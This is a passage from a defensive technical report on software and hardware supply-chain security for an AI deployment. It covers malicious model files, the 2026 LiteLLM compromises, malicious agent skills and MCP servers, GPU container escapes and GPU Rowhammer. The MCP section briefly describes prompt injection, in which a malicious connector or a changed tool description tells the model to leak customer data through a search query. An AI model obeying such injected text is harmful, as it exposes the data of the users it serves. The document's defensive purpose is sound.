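None of the patterns included a check of the model's provenance or hash. The conditions in the last group selected which model to load but did not verify that the file was the right one.

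This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon, but it does not rule them out, because the method looks for frequent patterns and would miss a check that only a few projects perform. The researchers also removed most text values from the graphs to simplify them. If a developer had fixed the model to one commit hash, that hash would have been a text value, so the graphs probably could not show it.

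The loading code contained 553 places where a developer loaded a flagged model in a way that matched its reported weakness. In 272 of them, the loading function offered no safeguard against unsafe pickles, and in 261 the developer had omitted or disabled one. The other 20 involved Keras and TensorFlow. Separately, developers turned on `trust_remote_code` in 48 places. The 261 may overstate the danger, because omitting PyTorch's weights-only setting is safe in recent versions, where it is on by default.

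### A flag is not proof of malice

Automatic scans produce the labels in Protect AI's database. Nguyen and colleagues caution that a reference to a flagged model in code doesn't show that anyone loaded the model, let alone that an attack took place. The flagged model with the most references is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for its own software tests.

Other counts, though made over different periods and with different methods, also suggest that malicious models are much rarer than flagged ones. Digregorio and colleagues cite a Hugging Face report that Protect AI had found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. They also cite a study that found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring the site.

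When malicious models are rare, even a scanner with a low false-positive rate can flag mostly benign ones. Suppose one model in 1,000 is malicious, and a scanner performs as ModelScan did on the PickleBall set, where it flagged 6.3% of benign models and 89.3% of malicious ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag about 63 benign ones and would probably flag the malicious one. Only about one flagged model in 70 would be malicious.

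A flag is still enough reason for the example company to choose another file, because proving a suspicious model harmless takes expert time and the same model is often available in the safetensors format.

### The procedure for the example company

The company's model is Qwen-7B, whose weights come as eight safetensors files. Someone who doesn't manage the production servers should download and check the model.

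1. **Choose a format that doesn't execute code.** Download only the safetensors files, the tokenizer and the configuration. Leave out duplicate weights in pickle format and saved training settings. Then set vLLM to accept only safetensors, because its automatic setting can fall back to pickle weights if it finds no others.

2. **Fix the exact revision and hash.** Request the model by its full commit hash, since a publisher can change what a branch name such as "main" refers to. Compute a SHA-256 hash of every file, including the configuration and prompt template, and have the deployment refuse any file that doesn't match.

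3. **Scan the whole folder.** With safetensors weights, the main purpose is to find a pickle that someone has included or renamed. Use two scanners with different designs, and include a harmless test file that both should flag. Count an error, an unsupported format or an unfinished scan as a failed check. "No issue" can mean only that the scanner doesn't understand the file.

4. **Convert the model in isolation if only a pickle is available.** Conversion opens the pickle, so any hidden code may run at this point. Use a temporary machine with no network connection, no credentials and no access to other systems, and keep the weights-only loader on. Copy out only the new safetensors file, check that its arrays have the expected names and sizes, and destroy the machine. If the loader refuses the file, choose another model and leave the protection on.

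5. **Refuse remote code.** Keep `trust_remote_code` off, and don't install packages because a model's page asks for them. The Qwen-7B repository includes Python files. If vLLM cannot load the model without them, the company should pick a model that vLLM supports directly. Otherwise an engineer must review the files at the fixed commit, and the company must maintain them as its own code.

6. **Record the result.** Attach the record to the model's entry in the bill of materials, and repeat the checks whenever a file changes.

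A converted file has a different hash from the publisher's original, so the record needs both hashes and the version of the conversion tool. For the safetensors files that the company downloaded directly, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | `Qwen/Qwen-7B` on Hugging Face, with the full commit hash |
| Files | Eight safetensors files, tokenizer, configuration and prompt template, each with its SHA-256 hash |
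| Scans | Name and version of each scanner, date, result for each file, and whether the test file triggered a warning |
| Conversion | None |
| Remote code | Off; no Python files from the repository in use |
| Approval | Name of the engineer and date |
| Behaviour learned in training | Not examined |

The last entry is there because a file scan does not check behaviour that the model learned in training. The scanners look for code, but a backdoor in the weights consists of ordinary numbers, so even a safetensors file can contain one. Finding such a backdoor requires testing the model itself.

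## Checking where packages and outside tools came from

A package can have the right name, a plausible version number and a valid hash but still contain an attacker's code. This happened to LiteLLM in March 2026. Attackers took over Trivy, one of the vulnerability scanners Zhou and colleagues tested, and used it to steal the LiteLLM maintainers' token for publishing releases.

### How a scanner exposed LiteLLM

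Many projects run Trivy in their build pipeline, the automated scripts that test, package and publish each release. They can install it as an ordinary program or use trivy-action, a ready-made step for GitHub's build service, GitHub Actions. Projects usually choose a version of such a step by its tag, a label that the step's owners can move to different code.

Aqua Security (2026), the company behind Trivy, dates the first theft to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's pipeline and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), a copy of the team's advisory, the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials.

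The table lists the events that followed, with times in UTC. The Trivy times come mainly from that advisory, and the LiteLLM times from Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March, 17:43 | Attackers move 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags, and all seven tags of the related setup-trivy, to code that steals credentials. They also start the release of a malicious Trivy 0.69.4. |
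| 18:22 | Trivy 0.69.4 becomes available for download. |
| About 21:42 | The Trivy team has removed version 0.69.4. Some altered trivy-action tags remain until about 05:40 the next day. |
| 22 March, 15:43 | The attackers publish two more malicious Trivy container images, which stay up for about ten hours. |
| 23 March | The attackers alter a build tool from Checkmarx, another security company, and register a web address that resembles LiteLLM's. |
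| 24 March, 10:39 | LiteLLM 1.82.7 appears on PyPI. |
| 10:52 | LiteLLM 1.82.8 appears. |
| 11:48 | Callum McMahon of FutureSearch reports the malware publicly on GitHub. |
| 12:44 | The attackers post 88 comments from 73 hijacked accounts in 102 seconds to bury the report, then close it with a LiteLLM maintainer's account. |
| Between 13:11 and 13:38 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM, which blocks all downloads of it. |
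| 15:27 | With both malicious releases deleted, PyPI lifts the quarantine. |

Early reports, including *Trivy github actions repo compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026), counted 75 altered tags out of 76. In both counts, the only unaltered tag was 0.35.0, which a GitHub setting had made impossible to change.

Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, trace the attack to LiteLLM's scanning script. The script installed Trivy through `apt`, a Linux package manager, which fetched the newest version each time. The malicious Trivy read the secrets in the pipeline, including the PyPI token. Snyk says the pipeline ran in GitHub Actions, whereas BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) points to CircleCI, a different build service. Snyk also lists the theft under 24 March, but the malicious version, 0.69.4, was available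 for only about three hours on 19 March. Unless the pipeline got a copy from a cache, the theft probably took place that evening, so the attackers would have held the token for five days.

The attackers used other stolen tokens in the meantime. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes a worm that republished dozens of JavaScript packages with malware inside. On 27 March, the attackers also published two malicious releases of `telnyx`, a Python package for telephone services.

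Both LiteLLM releases collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, encrypted them and sent them to the attackers. They also installed a program that regularly checked for new instructions. Version 1.82.7 did both when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway code. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, even if nothing uses LiteLLM.

McMahon noticed the malware only because it had a bug. He was testing a code editor plugin that installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. The start-up file launched Python, which ran the file again, and this repeated until his computer ran out of memory.

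### How long the releases were available, and how many people installed them

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the releases were live for about 40 minutes, and *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) repeats this. That figure cannot be right, because PyPI received the first report 79 minutes after the upload. Snyk gives about three hours, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is the best because PyPI runs the index and keeps its logs. A company searching its own logs should still use the longer window that LiteLLM recommends, 10:39 to 16:00.

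The download counts also differ. PyPI recorded more than 119,000, while InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports over 40,000. At PyPI's average of about 780 malicious downloads a minute, 40,000 would take 51 minutes, so the lower count probably covers only part of the period. Automated builds download the same package many times, so neither figure is the number of victims.

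PyPI also compared the malicious downloads with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute and concluded that 40–50% of all installs took the newest version.

### Why scanning did not help

No scanner could have matched the malicious releases to a public record while people were installing them. PYSEC-2026-2, the advisory that Openwall (2026) reproduces, gives no CVE number and appeared at 16:15 on 24 March, more than five hours after the first upload and after both releases had been deleted. Trivy's record also came too late. According to Robert's timeline, the Trivy team published its advisory on 21 March, and the NVD received the CVE on 23 March, four days after the attack.

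The scanner was a third-party tool with access to secrets. The altered trivy-action stole credentials first and then ran the usual scan, so a developer who read the scan report would have seen nothing odd. Snyk observes that the attackers chose tools that need wide access to work.

The example company can reduce this risk by running its scanner in a separate job. A scanner that matches versions needs the bill of materials and a current vulnerability database, but no cloud keys, model keys or publishing tokens. If LiteLLM had scanned and published in separate jobs, the malicious Trivy would have found no PyPI token to steal. The company also needs to list the scanner and its other build tools in its bill of materials, with fixed versions.

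### The second LiteLLM attack, in October 2026

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March by building a new pipeline with isolated environments, ending its use of long-lived PyPI tokens and starting to sign its container images. But attackers published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October, and LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" it.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a mistake in May.

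1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff removed the file and noted that they had to revoke the key, but never did so.
2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the agent system. There the attacker found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, which gave full control of every repository.
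3. The attacker used this access to steal the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to make the release pipeline fetch its source code from a malicious repository. The approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker switched them off with the owner's token.
5. One stolen identity started the release and another approved it. Normally a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office had to approve, but staff had relaxed this rule earlier that week to release fixes faster.

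The release was on PyPI for under two hours. The security company Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

In March, LiteLLM's official container image was safe because its build used fixed package versions. This time the images were malicious too. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the general labels `latest` and `main-stable` pointed to them, so an operator could have received the malware without choosing version 1.107.0.

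### Which defences would have worked

| Defence | Who has to apply it | March attack | October attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages pinned by hash | Operator | Stopped, unless the operator updated during the attack | Same |
| Build tools pinned to a commit or checksum | LiteLLM | Stopped | No effect |
| Three-day wait before installing | Operator | Stopped | Stopped |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | LiteLLM | Probably stopped | No effect |
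| Signatures | LiteLLM signs, operator checks | Stopped, if operators refused unsigned releases | No effect |
| Build provenance | LiteLLM publishes, operator checks | Stopped, if operators required it | Limited at best |
| Comparison with the public source | Operator or outside researchers | Stopped, if done before installing | Same |
| Model signing | Model publisher signs, operator checks | No effect | No effect |

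**Pinning packages by hash.** A lock file with hashes makes the installer reject any file except the one the company chose earlier. Such a lock file, made before the three malicious LiteLLM releases, would have kept them all out. It has to cover transitive dependencies, since McMahon never chose to install LiteLLM. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` records names and versions but not hashes. For container images, the company should use the digest, a hash of the image, because a publisher can move a label such as `latest` to a different image.

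But if an engineer had updated the lock file during the attack, the new file would have contained the malicious release's hash, and every later check would have passed. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, recommends a private package mirror that serves only approved versions. The mirror stops individual engineers from bypassing the lock file.

**Pinning build tools.** A project can select a GitHub Actions step by its commit hash, which nobody can point at different code. Most projects that did this with trivy-action were safe, but those pinned to a commit from before 9 April 2025 could still run the malicious copy of setup-trivy, because those commits fetched it by its tag. A pin doesn't cover anything that the pinned code downloads.

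Pinning trivy-action would not have helped LiteLLM, because LiteLLM installed Trivy through `apt`. It needed to fix the Trivy version and verify a checksum. Its repaired script specifies version 0.69.3 but doesn't verify a checksum, in the form that Korolevski and Polkovnychenko show. The omission is less serious because GitHub protects that release against changes.

The Python installers `pip` and `uv` can ignore releases less than a set number of days old. A three-day wait, as in PyPI's examples, would have kept out every malicious release of LiteLLM and `telnyx`, since none stayed available for four hours. It would not have protected users of trivy-action, because the attackers assigned old version numbers to new code.

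Waiting to install new releases works only if someone else finds the problem in time. A bug exposed the March malware, but a quieter attack could go undetected for longer, as the xz backdoor did for about five weeks in 2024. If everyone waited, fewer early users would notice faults, but this is a limited problem because security researchers scan new PyPI packages without waiting for victims.

**Short-lived publishing credentials.** PyPI's Trusted Publishers system replaces stored publishing tokens with ones that soon expire. The project tells PyPI which build workflow may publish its packages. When that workflow runs, the build service confirms the workflow's identity and PyPI issues a token. In March, the attackers probably used a token they had held for days, which would have expired under this system. But malware running in the publishing job could still use a new token immediately, so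 the scanner belongs in a different job.

An attacker with a compromised developer account can still publish a malicious package under Trusted Publishers, although Mozilla.ai argues that the arrangement prevents this. LiteLLM had adopted Trusted Publishers by April, but in the October attack, the attacker could use the owner's stolen account to rewrite the pipeline that PyPI trusted.

Sigstore is a free system for signing software. Its signing tool, cosign, has a "keyless" mode in which the signer proves an identity, such as a particular build workflow, and receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes. Cosign signs the file's hash with a temporary key and discards the key, and a public log records the signature and its time. An operator then checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected identity.

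The March attackers uploaded their packages straight to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline. If LiteLLM had already been signing every package, anyone who checked would have noticed that these had no signature. In October, LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malware, so a signature check would have passed. On 15 November, LiteLLM switched from a stored signing key to keyless signing, which leaves no stored key to steal but would not have stopped the October attack.

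Signatures can also help users identify safe releases after an attack. The Trivy team told users to check a signature's date as well as its presence, because the list of malicious Trivy files includes a signature for the 0.69.4 image. Version 0.69.2 has signatures from 1 March, before the attackers altered any release.

**Build provenance.** A build attestation is a signed statement of how a file was built. It usually includes the file's hash, the build service, the source repository and the commit. The in-toto framework provides a common format for these statements and lets a project define the steps a release must go through and who may perform each one. SLSA defines security levels for builds that indicate how far a reader can trust these statements. At build level 1, provenance only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service must generate and sign it. At level 3, the service must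 also isolate each build and keep the signing key away from the build's own scripts.

A release uploaded with a stolen token has no provenance from the official pipeline, so an operator who required that provenance would have refused both March releases. In October, the provenance would have listed the correct pipeline. An operator might still have detected the wrong source repository, but only if the build service recorded where the pipeline fetched its code and the operator compared that address with the expected one.

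**Comparison with the source.** In a reproducible build, an independent party compiles the public source and gets exactly the same file as the publisher. This is the strongest check on a package because it doesn't rely on the publisher's account or keys. The GitHub source contained neither the March nor the October malware, so an independent build would have differed from all three malicious releases.

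Few Python projects support exact rebuilding, but an operator can unpack a package and compare its files with the tagged source. LiteLLM did this after March to clear its earlier releases, and Singh (2026) did it for the October release in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*. The release's source archive did not match its version tag. It matched a later commit, except for five edited files and an extra folder that went into the finished packages. Four of the five edits were harmless and also appeared in legitimate releases. A check that rejected every difference would therefore have blocked good versions too, so someone has to examine what changed.

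**Model signing.** A model publisher can sign a list of the hashes of every file in a model folder. The operator can then detect a changed, missing or added file and see who signed the list. The list should include the wrapper and configuration files, because Arif and colleagues showed that an attacker could alter them. Model signing doesn't cover Python packages. If a publisher doesn't sign its model, the example company can sign the folder it approved, which at least lets it detect later changes.

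### Waiting before an update and patching quickly

A three-day wait also delays security fixes, and attackers may need less time than that to exploit a flaw. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) argue in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that attackers with AI agents can immediately use a public patch to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates to a project's dependencies, already skip the wait for all security fixes by default. This exception is broader than necessary, because most fixes are not urgent.

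The example company can make it a rule to wait three days before installing any new release, unless the release fixes a flaw that the company must repair within three days. Findings with deadlines of 14 or 60 days leave enough time for the wait. For the urgent fixes, the company replaces the wait with other checks.

1. Reduce the exposure immediately, using the measures for a flaw that has no fix.
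2. Install the exact version that the advisory names as fixed, and not simply the newest. An automatic updater that took the newest LiteLLM at noon UTC on 21 October would have installed the malware.
3. Compare the package with the version already running and with the tagged source. Stop if it adds a start-up file, hidden code or a new outside address.
4. Run it first on an isolated machine with fake credentials, and watch where it tries to connect.
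5. In production, allow outgoing connections only to an exact list of addresses. The malware of March and October used addresses that looked like LiteLLM's own, so a quick look at the logs might miss them.

Sometimes there is no conflict, because the fixed version is several days old by the time the advisory appears. LiteLLM (2026) released the fix for CVE-2026-42208, the SQL injection flaw, before publishing the advisory.

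LiteLLM now also offers a private registry that supplies fixes for the most severe flaws before it publishes them. This gives companies with access more time to test, but they install code that few outsiders have examined and that they cannot compare with public source until LiteLLM publishes it. They should still carry out steps 3 to 5, comparing the new code with the version they currently use.

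If a malicious release gets in, upgrading is not enough. Datadog Security Labs advise treating every credential the machine could reach as stolen, and rebuilding critical systems from a clean image. For the example company, those credentials include the key to every model behind its gateway. Both LiteLLM attacks depended on earlier failures to revoke credentials properly, at Trivy in March and LiteLLM in May. The company should therefore issue new credentials from a clean machine, revoke all the old ones together, and then test that the old ones no longer work.

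### Agent skills and Model Context Protocol servers

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent reads before doing a certain kind of task. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. The example company's database connector is an MCP server, which is a program that offers such tools.

In early 2026, Koi Security found that 341 of the 2,857 skills it examined on ClawHub, a public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, were malicious (about 12%). Most posed as useful tools and told the user to install a "prerequisite", which was malware that stole passwords and keys. The harmful part was often a sentence in the instructions, so a scanner that looks only for dangerous code would miss it.

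Many defences that worked for LiteLLM are weak here because the skill's author is the attacker. Pinning keeps the user on the malicious version. The signature and provenance record correctly identify the malicious author, and the published skill matches its source. Waiting before installing helps only if someone reports the skill. PyPI has the same problem on a larger scale, since most malware there arrives in new packages and people create 700 to 800 projects a day.

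A package's good record doesn't prove that its next version is safe either. In September 2025, Koi Security reported on `postmark-mcp`, an MCP server for sending email. The first fifteen versions had worked as expected, but the sixteenth began secretly sending a copy of every email to the package's author.

For each skill or MCP server, the company should take these steps.

1. **Ask whether it needs the package.** In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of `mistralai`, the official Python package for the models of the company Mistral AI. LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly and never installed the package.
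2. **Identify the publisher.** Follow the link to the tool from the website of the service it connects to, since anyone can choose a similar name in a registry.
3. **Read everything, including the text.** Reject a skill that asks the user or the agent to download a program, paste a command or switch off a protection.
4. **Install a fixed copy.** Many MCP set-up guides use a command that can download the newest version when the server starts. Replace it with an installation from a lock file.
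5. **Record the tool descriptions.** An MCP server sends the model a name, a description and an input format for each tool. The model reads the description as part of its prompt, so a changed description can alter its behaviour. Keep a hash of the full list and disconnect the server if it changes without approval.
6. **Limit what it can reach.** Give the database connector its own account with read-only access to the tables it needs, no other credentials, and no network access beyond the database. A malicious update could then still read those tables but would have nowhere to send them, except through its answers to the model.

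The last step matters most because it works even if every earlier check fails. In the example, it is incomplete because the same model can also call the web-search tool. A malicious connector could return text instructing the model to put customer data into a search query. The company should limit which data the model can send to the search service, or keep the two tools in separate applications.

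### Evidence for services that a customer cannot scan

The company cannot pin the hosted web-search service to one version, compare it with source code or delay its updates. In March, LiteLLM said the attack had not affected customers of its hosted version, but those customers could not check this themselves. The company has to ask the service's provider for evidence, and it can base some of its questions on the two LiteLLM attacks.

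| What to ask the provider | What a good answer contains | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which components do you run, and how do you track flaws in them? | A current bill of materials, or at least repair deadlines and recent results | Whether the list matches the running service |
| Who can change your release pipeline? | No single account can do it, and an alert follows any change to the approval rules | Whether staff relax the rules under pressure |
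| What do you do with an exposed key? | A time limit for revoking it, and a log of past cases | Cases that nobody noticed |
| Has an independent party examined your controls? | An audit report with its scope, its period and the exceptions found | Anything outside the scope or after the period |
| When will you tell us about incidents and changes? | A deadline in hours for incidents, and advance notice of major changes, both in the contract | Changes that the provider considers minor |

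Providers often refuse to share a component list, and a refusal need not rule a provider out. It is more concerning if a provider cannot explain how it revokes an exposed key, because a failure to revoke one led directly to the October attack.

A provider's early statements about an incident may be wrong or incomplete, even if the provider is open about it. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that some of LiteLLM's first updates in October proved inaccurate or incomplete. The contract should therefore require both a prompt first notice and a final report on the cause.

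The company can detect some unannounced changes itself by sending the same test requests every day and comparing the version number, response fields, error messages and response times with those from earlier days. Search results vary naturally, so the company should first record several weeks of normal variation. It can also publish a page with known text, search for it, and check that the service returns the text unaltered.

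For a hosted model, a fixed set of questions with known answers works better. If a model normally answers 84% of such questions correctly, as GPT-4 did in the prime-number benchmark that Cesarano and Monperrus cite, it would average 42 correct answers out of 50, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.84 × 0.16), or about 2.6. A fall to 51% would lower the average to between 25 and 26, which would be easy to detect. A fall to 80% would lower it by only two, which is well within normal variation, so detecting it would take many more questions or repeated tests.

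These tests cannot detect a provider that secretly copies the queries, or a change that affects only certain customers or inputs. The company can limit the damage by removing names and confidential details from queries before they leave its network. It should also give the service a key that works nowhere else and practise switching the tool off.

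## Checking chips, firmware and drivers

The example company owns its GPU servers, but it knows little more about their firmware than about the web-search provider's software. Package scanners are little help because the kernel, GPU driver and firmware are outside the container image. The company has to read the versions from each machine, compare them with the manufacturers' bulletins, and check that the machine is running the versions it reports.

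### Reading versions from each host

Suppose the company's servers run Linux and contain NVIDIA RTX A6000 cards, a 2020 workstation model that cloud providers also rent out. An administrator can read most firmware and driver versions with standard commands.

| Part | How to read the running version | Where its flaws appear |
|---|---|---|
| GPU driver and the card's own firmware | `nvidia-smi -q` | NVIDIA's bulletins |
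| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | `nvidia-ctk --version` | NVIDIA's bulletins, or the Linux distributor's records |
| Kernel | `uname -r` | The distributor's records |
| Server start-up firmware | `dmidecode -t bios` | The server maker's bulletins |
| Management controller | `ipmitool mc info` | Bulletins from the server maker and from the firm that wrote the firmware |
| Network card | `ethtool -i` and the interface name | The card maker's bulletins |

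The administrator should read the versions after a restart, because an old driver can stay in memory after someone installs a new one.

A single manufacturer may publish many separate bulletins. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) lists flaws in an inference server and two operating systems for network switches. A week later, the Centre's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) added a network manager and the DGX Spark desktop computer. An operator who followed only the GPU driver bulletins would have missed all of these. The bill of materials shows which product lines the operator needs to follow.

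These commands have one basic weakness. The version number comes from the device, and altered firmware can report the number of a clean release.

### Measured boot and device attestation

Attestation replaces the device's self-reported information with signed evidence. On a server, this evidence comes from the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. The process has six steps.

1. **Measure.** When the server starts, a small piece of protected code computes a hash of the next piece of firmware before running it. That piece does the same for the next, and so on up to the operating system.
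2. **Record.** The TPM combines each hash with the earlier ones in a register: R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(piece)), where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values. The register starts from a fixed value, and software cannot set it to a value of its choice. Malicious firmware therefore cannot erase a measurement that an earlier piece made of it.
3. **Challenge.** A separate machine, the verifier, sends the server a random number, so that an attacker cannot replay an old answer.
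4. **Sign.** The TPM signs the registers and the random number with a private key that never leaves the chip. A certificate from the TPM's maker helps the verifier confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. **Compare.** The verifier checks the certificate, signature and random number. It then compares the measurements with reference values for the firmware that the company has approved.
6. **Act.** If anything differs, the verifier withholds the keys that the server needs to do its work, and someone investigates.

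NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have supported a similar process since the Hopper generation, which began with the H100 in 2022. The GPU signs measurements of its firmware and settings with a key built into the chip, and NVIDIA publishes signed reference values for its firmware and drivers. The A6000 is older and lacks this feature, so the company can only read the versions the card reports.

Reference values for the server's own firmware are harder to get because many makers do not publish them. Operators often record the values from one of their own machines instead. If the company did this on the day of delivery, a server tampered with in transit would become the standard for all later checks. The company should first download firmware from the maker's site, check its signature and install it, and then record the values. Identically configured servers should produce the same firmware measurements,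 so the company should investigate any that differ.

A valid attestation result shows that the machine started with the firmware its maker released. Firmware with a flaw still passes, because the reference value is the hash of the flawed version. An old release with a published vulnerability also matches its own reference value, so the verifier needs a list of the versions the company still accepts. The measurements cover only start-up, so they do not change if an attacker later breaks into a running program. None of the three defects described next would have made attestation fail.

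### Escapes through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit is a program on the host that gives containers access to the GPU. It runs with full privileges while it handles files from the container image, so a bug in it can let a malicious image break out of its container.

Wiz found a vulnerability in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132. The toolkit checked a file path before using it, and a malicious image could change where the path led between the two steps. The image could then read all the host's files and take full control of the machine. Several cloud providers were vulnerable, and in some cases an attacker could have taken over a cluster shared by many customers.

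NVIDIA released an incomplete fix in September 2024. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* describes how the company's researchers discovered the problem while analysing the patch. Yupeng (2025), in *CVE-2025-23359*, credits Lei Wang of Huawei with finding a way around the fix. NVIDIA gave the bypass its own CVE number and fixed it in version 1.17.4, in February 2025. Until then, a company could have installed the official fix, scanned for CVE-2024-0132 and got a clean result on a host that was still vulnerable.

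According to Trend Micro, version 1.17.4 still has the flaw if an administrator turns on the `allow-cuda-compat-libs-from-container` option, which is off by default. A scanner that only compares version numbers cannot detect this, so the company also has to check the configuration file.

Researchers have continued to find flaws in the toolkit. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a different escape, CVE-2025-23266, which affected versions up to 1.17.7 and scored 9.0 for severity. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* reports another timing flaw, in versions up to 1.19.0. Red Hat lists its Linux releases as "not affected" because they include the corrected version, 1.19.1. A company that runs Red Hat's system but installed toolkit 1.19.0 directly from NVIDIA would still have the flaw.

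These flaws also expose a weakness in how the example company sorts its findings. It prioritizes components that accept data over the network, which the toolkit does not do. Wiz points out that internet exposure is irrelevant here because the attack arrives inside an image. The company should therefore treat the toolkit as exposed on any host that runs images from outside. The malicious LiteLLM images of October 2026 show how such an image could arrive under a trusted name.

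Wiz advises against relying on containers as the only barrier between workloads. A virtual machine around each group of containers adds a stronger one.

### A management-controller flaw that attackers exploited

A baseboard management controller is a small computer on a server's main board. Administrators use it to restart, repair or reinstall the server remotely, even when the main processor is off. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* explains that the controller's firmware runs outside the operating system's control and has full access to the server. Security software on the host therefore offers little protection against an intruder in the controller, and reinstalling the operating system may not remove the intruder.

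The security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085 on 11 March 2025. The flaw lets an attacker bypass the login of MegaRAC, AMI's management-controller firmware, and it received the maximum severity score of 10. CISA (2025) added it to the KEV catalog on 25 June, 106 days later. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, it was the first management-controller flaw in the catalog. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for federal agencies.

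Many operators may not have known that they had MegaRAC. Eclypsium names Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro among the manufacturers that use it. The example company's bill of materials lists the server maker as the producer of its controller firmware, so a search for "AMI" would find nothing. A library copied inside a Python package causes a similar problem. The company should ask the server maker who wrote the firmware and add that name to the entry.

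The company should also connect the controllers only to a separate management network that staff computers cannot reach. This reduces the danger from similar flaws that no one has published yet. An attacker who already controls a server may still be able to reach its controller, because many servers connect the two internally.

### Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in closely packed rows. If a program activates one row repeatedly in quick succession, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and change their bits. An attacker can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to alter data that their program has no permission to access. Researchers had studied Rowhammer on ordinary computer memory for a decade before a group at the University of Toronto showed that it also works on separate graphics cards.

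In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced eight bit flips in four memory banks of an A6000 GPU. They tested four of the flips on five image-recognition models. The most damaging flip reduced the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, from 80.26% to 0.02%.

One bit can do this because the models stored each weight in a 16-bit format with a five-bit exponent. Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 normally multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Two of the four flips hit this bit and ruined all five models, while the other two changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The published figures are the worst of 50 attempts for each model and flip, though eight attempts were usually enough.

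The team did not test language models, but many of them use BF16, a format whose highest exponent bit is in the same position. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) adds that the stored results of earlier prompts, which a model server can reuse for several requests, are exposed to bit flips in the same way.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA advised turning on error-correcting code (ECC). The card then stores extra check bits that let it correct one wrong bit in a small group and detect two. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory, or roughly 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes, so operators often leave it off. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two cloud providers that rented out cards with ECC off by default.

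*GPUBreach* also showed that an ordinary program could do worse than damage models, by altering the tables that control access to GPU memory and gaining full control of the host computer. The attack worked even when the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was on, but ECC stopped it.

It did not stop the next attack. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to activate the target rows far more often without triggering the memory's built-in defence. The table combines its results with those of the 2025 study.

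| GPU | Memory type | Bit flips per gigabyte, ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | GDDR6 | 72,768 |
| RTX A4500 | GDDR6 | 75,024 |
| RTX A5000 | GDDR6 | 377,552 |
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | 114,488 (16 in the 2025 study) |
| A10, L4, L40, RTX 3080 laptop and Ada-generation workstation cards | GDDR6 | None |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | None |
| A30 | HBM2 | None |
| A100 | HBM2e | None, but only the weaker 2025 method was tried |

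At these rates, two or three flips sometimes fall in the same small group of bits. The researchers turned ECC on and attacked four memory banks of an A6000 for about a day each. They caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, about one an hour. Each error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the GPU. If a reset takes 18 minutes, as in an earlier study of cloud machines, the server would be down almost 23% of the time.

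They also found a triple flip that ECC "corrected" to a wrong value without stopping anything. An ordinary program used this flip to take control of the host, even with ECC and the IOMMU on. The 26 usable detected errors allowed the same takeover only with the IOMMU off, because the card shuts down its programs within about ten milliseconds. Finding usable flips took four days, and the attack took under two minutes.

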